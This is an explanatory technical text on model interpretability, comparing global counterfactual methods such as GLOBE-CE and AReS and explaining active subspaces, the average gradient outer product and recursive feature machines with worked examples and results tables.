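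Raising x₁ by 1 for every input brings half the group to the target, and raising it by 2 brings the whole group there. If the step size can differ between inputs, the same direction brings the whole group to the target with an average change of 1.375. Adding x₄ as a second direction would lower the average to 1.21, because the last input could then reach the target with a smaller change.

For a linear model, a second direction is never necessary. Let the score be y = w·x + b, with the boundary at y = 0, and let C be a diagonal matrix of feature costs. Ley and colleagues show that the change with the smallest L2 cost is

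δ = −y · C⁻²w / ‖C⁻¹w‖²

Only y depends on the input, so the best direction is the same for everyone and only the distance they must move differs. If the boundary is curved, one direction may still work for everyone, but it isn't guaranteed to require the smallest change for each input.

Any method for finding local counterfactuals can supply the direction. In their experiments, Ley and colleagues used random sampling:

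1. Draw many random translations, all with the same cost c. They set c to 2, where 1 is the cost of changing a category or moving a numerical feature by a tenth of its range.
2. Apply each translation to every input in the group and record its coverage.
3. Keep the translation with the highest coverage. To get several directions, add them one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.
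4. Multiply each chosen translation by a range of values of k and record the smallest value that works for each input. The range ran from 0 to 5, so no change could cost more than 10.

Two settings control sparsity. The first limits how many features each translation may change. The second is a power p to which the sampler raises random numbers between 0 and 1. With p = 5, 0.9 becomes 0.59 and 0.5 becomes 0.03, so a high p concentrates most of the change in a few features without making the others exactly zero.

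Fixing the cost makes the coverage figures comparable, but it also makes the search favour directions that help inputs near the boundary. A direction that works well only for distant inputs may cover none of them at a cost of 2. The greedy rule also selects features for how much they increase coverage, not for how much they reduce the cost. In the example above, raising x₁ by 2 covers all four inputs, so the rule does not add x₄, even though x₄ would reduce the cost of the last input's change by a third.

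Ley and colleagues justify the design by arguing that people can interpret a range of magnitudes more easily than a range of directions. This is plausible, since with one direction the step sizes for a thousand applicants fit in a histogram, while a thousand directions over 23 features would fill a table of 23,000 numbers. But the argument depends on the reader being able to interpret the shared direction, which may involve many features. Ley and colleagues report that participants in their user study interpreted GLOBE-CE's explanations considerably faster than those of a rival method, but the displays differed in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of varying only the step size.

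### Changes between categories

Adding a number to a categorical feature, such as someone's job, has no obvious meaning. Models usually represent such a feature as a list with a 1 in the position of the current category and 0 everywhere else. GLOBE-CE adds kδ to this list and chooses the category with the largest entry as the new value.

For a feature with four possible values, let δ = (0, −1, 1, ½). An input with value i switches to value 3 once k(1 − δᵢ) is greater than 1. Inputs with value 2 switch when k passes ½, those with value 1 when it passes 1, and those with value 4 when it passes 2. Value 3 has the largest entry in δ, so no input can switch to any other value. Ley and colleagues prove that, in general, a translation of a categorical feature is equivalent to a set of If/Then rules that all have the same Then, and that a larger k can only add rules.

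They use this to present a direction as a cumulative chart. Here is one for German Credit, with F1 to F4 as codes for the categories.

| Rule added | Coverage so far | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| If account status is F2, then F4 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| If account status is F3, then F4 | 36.0% | 1.00 |
| If account status is F1, then F4 | 81.2% | 1.00 |
| If telephone is F2, then F1 | 83.7% | 1.02 |
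| If employment is not F4, then F4 | 93.9% | 1.12 |

Changing the account status alone reverses the model's decision for four fifths of the refused applicants. With categories, however, k no longer directly measures how much a person has to change. At the same k, one person may have to change category while another already has the target value and doesn't have to change anything.

### Coverage, cost and time against AReS

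The main method used for comparison in the experiments was AReS, which Rawal and Lakkaraju published in 2020. AReS explains a model with three-part rules, such as "if sex is male, and if salary is below $50,000, then raise salary above $50,000". It divides numerical features into bins, collects combinations of values that are common in the data, and builds every valid rule from them. An optimiser then selects a small set of these rules, at most 20 in these experiments. With n common combinations, there can be up to n³ candidate rules, so the search is slow.

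Ley and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets: COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit, Default Credit (missed card payments) and HELOC (home equity loans). Each entry below gives coverage, average cost and computing time.

| Model and dataset | AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s | 70%, 1.46, 9 s |
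| Neural network, German Credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s | 90%, 1.1, 3 s |
| Neural network, Default Credit | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s | 100%, 1.1, 8 s |
| Neural network, HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s | 95%, 3.8, 5 s |
| XGBoost, COMPAS | 45%, 1.9, 205 s | 78%, 1.8, 10 s | 91%, 1.4, 12 s |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 61%, 1.5, 2,092 s | 95%, 1.02, 5 s | 83%, 1.03, 6 s |
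| XGBoost, Default Credit | 11%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 96%, 1.1, 3 s | 100%, 0.7, 6 s |
| XGBoost, HELOC | 2%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 58%, 2.4, 5 s | 80%, 2.4, 6 s |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 79%, 1.5, 506 s | 83%, 1.20, 8 s | 84%, 1.18, 12 s |
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 85%, 1.3, 3,566 s | 82%, 1.2, 3 s | 91%, 1.3, 4 s |
| Logistic regression, Default Credit | 31%, 1.2, 9,999 s | 100%, 1.0, 3 s | 100%, 1.0, 7 s |
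| Logistic regression, HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 100%, 0.5, 3 s | 100%, 0.5, 4 s |

XGBoost is a program for building boosted decision trees. One direction had higher coverage than AReS in 11 of the 12 cases and never took more than ten seconds. AReS sometimes has the lower average cost, but cost comparisons are informative only where coverage is similar, because the average includes only inputs whose predictions changed. A method that covers 5% of the group, presumably the easiest 5%, will have a low average cost.

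The comparison disadvantages AReS in some respects. Ley and colleagues wrote their own implementation and ran it on the whole population, although examining subgroups is one of AReS's strengths. They also wrote a faster version, Fast AReS, that evaluates only some of the candidate rules. It finished every run in about two minutes or less and raised coverage for the HELOC neural network from 5% to 52%. Slow search, rather than the use of rules, therefore caused much of the original gap on that dataset. One direction still had higher coverage than Fast AReS in nine of the 12 cases.

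GLOBE-CE also did better than AReS in a retest by other researchers. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on a different neural network trained on HELOC. AReS had a success rate of 28% and took 13 seconds, while GLOBE-CE had a success rate of 100% and took two seconds. The AReS figures differ widely between the two papers. This illustrates a complaint in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) that papers in the field use different models, data splits and metrics, so an apparent advantage may come from the set-up. The *CEL* benchmark runs 14 counterfactual methods, including AReS and GLOBE-CE, under one protocol on 18 datasets.

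### One direction or three

For XGBoost on HELOC, using three directions instead of one raised coverage from 58% to 80% at the same average cost. This may be because the trees treat different applicants differently, so no single direction suits them all. The logistic regression on the same data fits this explanation, since its boundary is flat and one direction covered everyone.

For XGBoost on German Credit, coverage fell from 95% with one direction to 83% with three. The cause must be a difference in samples or settings between the two searches, not the model. If both searches had drawn the same random translations, the greedy rule would have picked the same first direction in each, and adding two more could not have lowered coverage. The fall amounts to only about 24 of the 197 refused applicants in the training data. But it shows that two runs can differ by 12 percentage points for reasons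 unrelated to the number of directions, and Ley and colleagues give no range over repeated runs. Some of the 22-point rise on HELOC could therefore be luck. Repeating the search with several random seeds, and always including the single best direction in the set of three, would separate the effect of adding directions from chance variation between runs.

Low coverage may also mean that the search missed a good direction. On Digits, a handwritten-digit dataset with 64 inputs per image, Furman and colleagues found that GLOBE-CE changed none of the predictions. Their own method, which finds the direction by gradient descent, changed all of them with one shared direction. That direction had a length of about 17, which is large when each input ranges from 0 to 16, so GLOBE-CE's limit on step size may have contributed to its failure as much as its random sampling did.

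Ley and colleagues' results suggest that better search methods help. Choosing the direction by gradient descent did slightly better than random sampling for the neural network on HELOC, though not on German Credit. For XGBoost on Default Credit, sampling important features more often helped.

### Can people use the result to find bias?

Ley and colleagues want global counterfactuals to reveal recourse bias, where one group needs harder changes than another to get a favourable decision. Incomplete coverage or directions that require larger changes than necessary can hide such a bias, or suggest one where none exists. If two groups are equally far from the boundary but the search finds a poor direction for one of them, the model will look unfair. Assessing bias also depends on how hard each change is in real life. Ley and colleagues regard measuring this difficulty as an unsolved problem and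 use unit costs as a placeholder.

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and gave half of them explanations from AReS and half from GLOBE-CE. Three people in the AReS group and four in the GLOBE-CE group failed a question that checked their understanding of the concepts. The researchers removed these people, made the groups equal in size, and analysed eight responses per method.

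| Model | Saw a bias, AReS | Described it correctly, AReS | Saw a bias, GLOBE-CE | Described it correctly, GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Linear model | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The decision tree set stricter conditions for women, but recourse was harder for men. Most refused women needed a change that cost only 1, and the rest needed one that cost 3, for an average of 1.2. Most refused men needed a change that cost 2, for an average of 1.9. Both groups of participants read the same rules, but the GLOBE-CE group also saw each rule's cost and the share of people it applied to. Nobody could have worked out the answer without these numbers. The result shows that people need the distribution of costs, but it provides little evidence about directions, since a program could print the same numbers beside AReS's rules.

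The linear model was a fairer test of the explanations themselves. Ley and colleagues added an artificial group of foreign workers to the HELOC data and raised their recourse costs. GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the true minimum, as expected for a linear model, where a single direction is optimal. Seven of the eight AReS participants said they found it hard to describe the bias. Four of the eight GLOBE-CE participants answered correctly and none of the AReS participants did, but with groups this small the difference is weak evidence (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08). The study did not include a curved boundary, where GLOBE-CE's directions could also mislead.

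### Learning how many directions to use

GLOBE-CE leaves the number of directions to the user. Group-wise methods divide the inputs into groups and find a change for each. Some, such as GLANCE, generate a separate counterfactual for each input and cluster the results, while T-CREx divides the input space with decision trees. Furman and colleagues instead learn the groups and directions together. Input xₙ becomes xₙ + kₙd, where d is one of a shared set of directions and kₙ is the input's own step size. Gradient descent adjusts the directions, the step sizes and the assignment of inputs to directions, and minimises a sum of

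- the distance that the inputs move,
- a penalty for predictions that do not change by a set margin,
- a penalty for ending up where the training data are sparse,
- penalties for splitting an input between directions and for using many directions,
- and a small penalty for directions that resemble each other.

The search starts with as many directions as inputs, and the penalties make it merge directions. In one experiment, it kept about 510 directions when the only requirement was to change the predictions. With the penalty on the number of directions at its standard weight, it kept about 17. At a tenth of that weight, it kept between 38 and 87, depending on the other settings. All of these solutions changed every prediction. The method therefore can't determine how many directions a model has, because the number depends on the penalty weight the user chooses.

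For a logistic regression on HELOC, Furman and colleagues also ran the method with a fixed number of groups, which they raised from two to ten. The success rate stayed at 98–99% and the average distance between 0.37 and 0.40, as expected for a flat boundary. The extra directions improved plausibility. The share of changed inputs that landed where real examples of the target class are reasonably common rose from 51% to 65%.

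Using fewer groups can also mean much larger changes. On Digits, the method needed about three groups while T-CREx needed 91, but it moved inputs an average distance of 16.4, compared with 0.15 for T-CREx. The method also needs a model with usable gradients and does not handle categorical features, so it could not replace GLOBE-CE on German Credit, where most features are categorical.

*DISCOVER* (2026) is a solver for distributional counterfactuals, which change a whole distribution of inputs instead of assigning a direction to each group. Its survey of the field also lists methods that coordinate changes across several people and methods that use mathematical optimisation to handle numerical and categorical features together. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the trade-offs between local and global counterfactuals as poorly understood.

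Furman and colleagues explained a neural network's refusals on HELOC using only five features that borrowers could plausibly change, and got six groups. All six directions reduced the share of available revolving credit, such as credit card limits, that borrowers were using. For the largest group, that was the main change. Other groups also needed a longer record of well-managed accounts or a large reduction in instalment debt. A single direction for all refused applicants would have blended these cases into one recommendation.

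## Low-dimensional subspaces found from gradients

Counterfactual methods look for a change in the input that reaches a target output. An analyst can also look, without a target, for the directions in which a model's output changes most across its likely inputs. The gradient gives this direction at one input, and averaging over many inputs gives the directions for the whole model. If a few directions account for nearly all of the change, they span an active subspace.

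### Calculating the subspace

At an input x, the directional derivative along a unit vector v is v·∇f(x). It can be positive at some inputs and negative at others, so the method squares it before averaging:

average of (v·∇f(x))² = vᵀCv, where C = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

C is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of f's partial derivatives with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. The unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the mean squared directional derivative of f along v. Each later eigenvector maximizes vᵀCv among unit vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. No eigenvalue can be negative, because each is an average of squares. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, note that an eigenvalue is zero only if f is constant along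 its eigenvector.

The average runs over a distribution of inputs that the analyst chooses, and computing it exactly is usually impractical. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, estimate it from a sample:

1. Draw N inputs independently from the chosen distribution.
2. Compute the gradient at each one.
3. Average ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the N inputs to estimate C.
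4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the result, and order them from largest eigenvalue to smallest.
5. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. The eigenvectors before the gap span the active subspace.

For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄, the gradient is (2, 1, x₄, x₃). If the four inputs are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), C can be worked out by hand.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
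|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 5, 1, 1 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue 5 is (2, 1, 0, 0). The direction with eigenvalue 0 is (1, −2, 0, 0), and moving the input along it never changes the output. Every direction that mixes only x₃ and x₄ has eigenvalue 1. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the active subspace has one dimension.

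Three eigenvalues are non-zero, which matches the three linear combinations this function depends on. Constantine and Gleich point out that, for a multi-index function, C has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are index directions. For a single-index function, one gradient gives the direction, as long as the link function isn't flat where the gradient is taken.

Some simple functions have no active subspace, such as Constantine and Diaz's example of the squared distance from the origin. Its gradient points outwards everywhere, so with uniformly distributed inputs all the eigenvalues are equal. The output depends only on the distance from the origin, which is not a linear combination of the inputs, so only a nonlinear version of the method could use it.

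Constantine and Diaz list engineering and scientific models in which researchers have found active subspaces, including models of solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and the spread of Ebola. These models have 5 to 100 inputs. The list supports the belief that low-dimensional structure is common, but it includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often the search fails.

### The difference from principal component analysis

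Principal component analysis (PCA) also takes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of averages, but its matrix is the covariance of the inputs. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, without using the model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observe in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* that moving along the first principal component does not necessarily change the model's output much.

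With independent standard normal inputs, all four PCA eigenvalues equal 1, so PCA doesn't rank any direction above another. Now suppose x₁ and x₂ vary together, mostly along (1, −2), with a variance of 100 in that direction. PCA would then rank that direction first, even though it is the only one that never affects the output. C would stay the same, because the gradient of this function doesn't depend on x₁ or x₂.

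Both methods can replace a long input with a short summary. *Operator Surrogates* (Schwab, Westermann and Zech, 2026) lists them among the data-driven ways to do this when building fast approximations to physical simulations. Both methods also depend on the units of the inputs, and Constantine and Gleich assume every input has already been scaled to the same range.

### What the discarded directions contribute

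Suppose an analyst keeps r directions and lets z stand for the r weighted sums they define. The best approximation to f that uses only z, judged by mean squared error, is the average output among inputs that share the same z. Call it g(z). Cui and colleagues give the bound

average of (f(x) − g(z))² ≤ K · (λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d)

where λᵣ₊₁ to λ_d are the discarded eigenvalues. It follows from the Poincaré inequality, by which the variance of a function is at most K times its mean squared gradient. With z fixed, the output can vary only through the discarded directions, and its mean squared gradient in those directions is the sum of their eigenvalues. The function must be absolutely continuous, which rules out jumps, and must have a finite mean square. K depends on the distribution of the inputs. Cui and colleagues leave it unspecified, but for independent standard normal inputs it is known to be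 1.

In the worked example, the output has variance 6, of which 2x₁ + x₂ contributes 5 and x₃x₄ contributes 1. Keeping only the direction (2, 1, 0, 0) therefore explains 5/6 of the variance and leaves an error of 1. The bound gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, twice the actual error, because x₃x₄ adds to two eigenvalues through its derivatives with respect to x₃ and x₄ but contributes only once to the variance.

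Small discarded eigenvalues guarantee a small error (for a moderate K), but large ones don't imply a large error, because eigenvalues measure how steep the function is, and a steep function may still vary little. For example, we can add a fifth standard normal input, x₅, and a small, fast ripple, 0.1 sin(20x₅). The ripple's slope is 2cos(20x₅), so its eigenvalue is about 2, and x₅ ranks above x₃ and x₄. But the ripple adds only 0.005 to the variance, 1/200 of what the product adds.

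### How many gradients, and why the gap matters

Constantine and Gleich work out how many gradients the estimate needs when the length of the gradient never exceeds some limit L. To get the k-th eigenvalue to within a fraction ε of its true value, with high probability, it is enough for N to be of the order of

(L²/λ₁) · (λ₁/λₖ)² · log(d) / ε²

The number of gradients needed depends on the number of inputs d only through its logarithm, although L² may also grow as more inputs affect the output. Smaller eigenvalues require more gradients. In the worked example, λ₁/λ₂ = 5, so the guarantee for the second eigenvalue takes 25 times as many gradients as for the first. The result doesn't strictly apply to normally distributed inputs, because x₃ and x₄ are unbounded and so the gradient is too. Inputs distributed uniformly between −√3 and √3 give the same matrix C, with L² = 11.

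Estimating the eigenvectors depends on the gap. Constantine and Gleich measure the distance between the true and estimated subspaces on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other. If the error in C is at most ε times λ₁, the distance is at most

4ελ₁ / (λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)

provided that ε is no more than a fifth of the gap divided by λ₁. Here is what this gives for the worked example.

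| Directions kept | Gap to the next eigenvalue | Largest ε allowed | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 5ε |
| 2 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 20ε |

For small ε, the number of gradients grows as 1/ε², so guaranteeing the same accuracy for three directions takes about 16 times as many gradients as for one. No number of gradients can determine the two-dimensional subspace, because every direction in the plane of x₃ and x₄ has the same eigenvalue. The choice of direction in that plane still affects the error. Adding x₃ alone or x₄ alone to the first direction leaves the error at 1, but adding an equal mixture of x₃ and x₄ halves it.

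Users of PCA often keep enough directions to reach a set share of the eigenvalue total. Here, an 80% threshold would keep two directions, since 5 + 1 is 86% of 7, but the second direction would depend on the sample. Constantine and Gleich therefore recommend choosing the dimension by the gap between eigenvalues. Cui and colleagues instead use a 95% threshold to count the active directions inside a network's layers. A threshold makes sense for compressing a model, where only the total error matters, but directions need to be well determined to be interpreted, and that requires a gap.

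In practice, nobody knows L or the true eigenvalues in advance. Constantine and Gleich suggest N = αk·log(d), where k is the number of eigenvalues to examine and α is between 2 and 10. With 100 inputs and k = 7, this gives about 65 to 320 gradients. They then bootstrap by drawing N gradients from the sample with replacement, recomputing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and repeating this 100 to 10,000 times. If the ranges for two successive eigenvalues don't overlap, the gap between them is probably real. If the recomputed subspaces are often at a distance near 1 from the original, the sample hasn't determined the subspace. The bootstrap reuses the same N gradients, so it can't detect a region that the sample missed.

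These methods assume that the model has useful gradients. If a program can't compute them, finite differences can approximate them when there are not too many inputs. Constantine and Gleich show that the resulting bias in the eigenvalues shrinks at the same rate as the error in the gradients. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so C is a matrix of zeros.

### What averaging does to signs

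Squaring prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it also discards their signs. For example, half the members of a group might have x₃ = 3 and the other half x₃ = −3, with every other coordinate equal to 0. All of them would then have an output of 0.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient where x₃ = 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient where x₃ = −3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
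| Diagonal of C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The mean gradient is zero in x₄, although x₄ has the strongest effect on every member of the group. The leading eigenvector of C is the x₄ direction, with eigenvalue 9, followed by (2, 1, 0, 0) with eigenvalue 5. But a gradient and its negative have the same outer product, so C doesn't show which way to move. For example, if the target output is 4, raising x₄ by 4/3 for everyone brings half the group to 4 and the other half to −4.

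Constantine and Diaz contrast squared-derivative measures, which are unsigned, with the signed coefficients of a linear model fitted to the output. Such a fit wouldn't help here, because the two halves of the group would cancel, as they do in the mean gradient. A better check is to compute v·∇f(x) at every sampled input and look at the distribution. Along x₄, the value is 3 for half the group and −3 for the rest. Along (2, 1, 0, 0), scaled to length 1, it is √5 for everyone. The distributions show that a shared translation works along (2, 1, 0, 0) but not along x₄.

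Individual step sizes, as in *GLOBE-CE*, would solve this if they could be negative. *GLOBE-CE* used only non-negative step sizes in its experiments, so a single direction along x₄ would have reached only half of this group.

The leading direction can have a large effect over a finite step, even though its sign is lost. Cui and colleagues used it to attack image classifiers. They looked for one small pattern that would cause as many misclassifications as possible when added to every picture in a dataset. At each iteration they computed the AGOP of the classifier's loss, moved along the top eigenvector and adjusted the step size by trial. The resulting pattern misled the networks far more often than a random one and around 20% more often than patterns from existing methods. This is a stricter test of the direction than an eigenvalue, because it measures predictions after the input is changed.

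### The same matrix in trained networks

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* proposes that networks build their features from the directions to which their output is most sensitive. If this is right, the AGOP would describe what a network has learned as well as how it responds. Let W be the weight matrix of one layer in a trained, fully connected network. The hypothesis is that WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the rest of the network, taken with respect to that layer's input. WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction, so for the first layer the hypothesis connects the weights to directions in input space.

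The researchers tested this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, using 96-by-96-pixel images. They trained networks to recognise attributes such as a smile or a necktie and correlated the entries of the two matrices for the first layer. The correlation was 0.970 for neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlations were above 0.85.

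Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. If we write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), where W is now the first layer, the AGOP equals WᵀMW, where M is the average gradient outer product of g. W therefore appears on both sides of the comparison, and the hypothesis amounts to the claim that M makes little difference apart from scale. The researchers also started the first layer's weights near zero in the tabular experiments, which favoured agreement, since they found higher correlations for networks that started this way.

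Their proofs cover only special cases, not the usual one in which every layer of a non-linear network learns from many examples over many steps. Some results apply to training on a single example, or for a single step, with all layers but one held fixed. Others apply to two-layer linear networks. The result for deep non-linear networks assumes normally distributed inputs and random, extremely wide later layers, and it simplifies how gradients pass through those layers. It holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not, so it helps explain why the two matrices agree but not how training produces particular features.

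The AGOP proved useful for finding out what a network relied on. The researchers trained a network to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, and it reached an accuracy of 90.79%. The largest entries on the diagonal of the AGOP belonged to pixels around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test picture with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to about 64%. People who wear lipstick probably often wear eye make-up too, which would make the eyes a good clue. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used the AGOP to choose the most sensitive pixels around the eyes but didn't optimise the choice around the mouth. Still, the small drop for the lips is hard to explain if the network relied mainly on them.

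In another test, the researchers planted a known feature by adding a small star to the corner of pictures of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. The diagonal of the AGOP highlighted the star, and the network relied almost entirely on the star to classify the pictures.

These diagonals are often close to sparse. For several face attributes, the researchers kept only the 2% of pixel values with the largest entries, 553 in all, and trained new networks on those values alone, which consistently raised accuracy. In these tasks, a low-dimensional analysis identified a sparse set of inputs that was sufficient for training.

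### Recursive feature machines

The AGOP can be computed for any differentiable model, so the same paper uses it to give feature learning to kernel machines, which ordinarily have none. A kernel machine predicts the output at x from the training examples, giving more weight to those that are close to x. A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns what "close" should mean:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
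2. Fit the kernel machine, measuring the squared distance between x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat the last two steps a few times.

After the update, the kernel gives more weight to differences along directions that strongly affect the output and almost none to differences along irrelevant directions. On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs had an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 82.0% for random forests and 79.4% for neural networks. The same kind of kernel without feature learning averaged 83.8%, so learning features added a modest 1.6 percentage points.

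On 12 face-image tasks from CelebA, the top eigenvector of the RFM's matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of WᵀW from a network's first layer. The two models differ in structure and training procedure, so a direction they share probably reflects the data and the task more than the peculiarities of either model.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this behaviour for a linear version with several outputs. It assumes that the true relationship depends on only a few directions and that the inputs vary equally in all directions. With unlimited data, the first update then identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of the directions within it. With n examples and d input dimensions, the error in the learned matrix shrinks in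 proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data. The error doesn't build up over iterations, even though each one reuses the same examples.

Cheng and colleagues also identify the solution the procedure reaches, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that favours predictors depending on few directions. A small number of dominant directions in an RFM may therefore come partly from the method, as with the deep networks that Parkinson and colleagues studied. For non-linear networks, Cheng and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Boix-Adserà and others derive the geometry of a network's features at the end of training and relate it to the AGOP.

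Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study training examples so thinly spread that a model can fit each one independently of the others. They prove that, when the size of the gradients and offsets is limited, the classifier with the lowest training loss varies at each training example only along the direction of that example. Because each example has its own direction, a small set of directions may not be enough to describe the model.

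If the gradient at each training example xᵢ is a multiple of xᵢ, the AGOP is a weighted average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. This is the matrix PCA uses, apart from the weights and the centring of the data. The AGOP's top eigenvectors would then mainly show how the examples are distributed, which a gradient-based method should avoid. In real networks, the gradients only approach this alignment with the examples. Walker and colleagues found less alignment when they enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, and more in larger networks.

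### Reading the matrix, and features that matter only sometimes

Even a well-estimated direction can be hard to interpret. Constantine and Diaz ask what a climate scientist should make of learning that three times a cloud parameter plus twice a radiation parameter is an important combination. They therefore convert the subspace into one score for each input. On two small engineering models, with six and seven inputs, these scores ranked the inputs much as standard sensitivity measures did. One of those measures is the diagonal of C, which can be computed without eigenvectors.

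*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses both the diagonal and the eigenvectors. Its model, also called xRFM, is an extension of RFMs for tabular data. The model had the lowest error of the methods compared on the 100 regression datasets in the TALENT benchmark and ranked third on the classification datasets, so its accuracy alone is a reason to use it.

The diagonal gives the mean squared rate of change for each input separately. The top eigenvector gives the proportions in which to change the inputs together to change the output most. In the worked example, the diagonal is (4, 1, 1, 1), so all four inputs matter and x₁ matters most. The top eigenvector is (2, 1, 0, 0), which omits x₃ and x₄, so someone who read only the eigenvector would wrongly conclude that those two inputs were irrelevant.

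The two readings also differed on real data. Beaglehole and colleagues trained xRFM to identify breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei. The mean number of concave points was the most important feature on the diagonal, but the standard error of the nuclei's compactness was the most important in the top eigenvector, where its sign was opposite to that of concavity. They conclude that compactness is less uniform in benign cells than in malignant ones. The eigenvector supports only the claim that the two features tend to push the prediction in opposite directions. One also has to know that concave points are a sign of malignancy to tell which direction indicates cancer.

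The off-diagonal entries of the matrix also don't reveal interactions, although Beaglehole and colleagues describe some pairs of features in a dataset of taxi tips as having "neutral or synergistic effects". An off-diagonal entry is the average product of two rates of change, so it is positive whenever both inputs tend to push the output the same way. In the worked example, the entry is 2 for x₁ and x₂, whose effects simply add, and 0 for x₃ and x₄, which interact.

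A single matrix for the whole dataset also merges features that matter in different circumstances. Beaglehole and colleagues show this with a synthetic function that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. An ordinary RFM identifies all seven inputs as relevant but does not separate the two cases.

xRFM handles this by dividing the data first. It fits a preliminary model to a random subset, takes the top eigenvector v of its AGOP, and splits the data at the median value of v·x. It repeats this on each half until the groups are small enough, then trains a separate RFM on each group. In the synthetic example, the first split was on x₀, and the two resulting models each identified the right three inputs.

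The split succeeds here because x₀ has a strong effect on the output. In the group with opposed halves, x₃ determines whether raising x₄ increases or decreases the output, but the entry for x₃ in the AGOP is zero. The top eigenvector points along x₄, which has the same value for everyone, so splitting on it wouldn't separate the halves. Splitting at the median is also a limitation, because if the relevant features changed for only a tenth of the data, one split in the right direction would still leave a mixed group.

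The size at which splitting stops also matters. Beaglehole and colleagues typically allow up to 60,000 examples in a group, so most small datasets get a single matrix and don't benefit from splitting. This was true of their models for breast cancer and California house prices. The taxi data were large enough to split, and pickup location was important for predicting tips in one group but less important in another.

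Beaglehole and colleagues judged these results mainly by whether they made sense. For example, longitude was the most important feature for Californian house prices, which fits the idea that homes near the coast cost more. But the lipstick detector shows that a plausible feature may not be the one the model uses most. The researchers say it would be important to compare the AGOP with Shapley values, gradient-based scores and the importance measures built into decision trees, but they leave this to future work. The breast cancer model would be a good place to start, because the diagonal and top eigenvector of its AGOP point to different features. Changing the concave points and the compactness error separately, by realistic amounts, would show which alters more predictions.

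## How the choice of coordinates decides what looks simple

Sparse directions and the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP both depend on how an analyst describes the input. Changing the units can completely change the top eigenvector, although a sparse direction stays sparse. If the analyst rotates the axes instead, the eigenvectors still point the same way, but a sparse direction can become dense.

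### Rotated and rescaled inputs

Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ and describe the same inputs with four new coordinates:

u₁ = (2x₁ + x₂)/√5, u₂ = (x₁ − 2x₂)/√5, u₃ = (x₃ + x₄)/√2, u₄ = (x₃ − x₄)/√2

This is a rotation, so it preserves lengths and angles. The function becomes √5·u₁ + u₃²/2 − u₄²/2. A step along (2, 1, 0, 0), which changed two of the original inputs, now changes only u₁, while raising x₁ alone now changes both u₁ and u₂. The function also becomes sparse, because u₂ has no effect. The interaction between x₃ and x₄ disappears, because u₃ and u₄ contribute separately.

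The model's behaviour is the same in both descriptions, so whether it uses few inputs, or whether two inputs interact, depends on the coordinates used to describe it. The original inputs have the advantage of meaning something to people. For example, a borrower can act on advice to pay off a debt but would struggle to act on advice to raise u₃.

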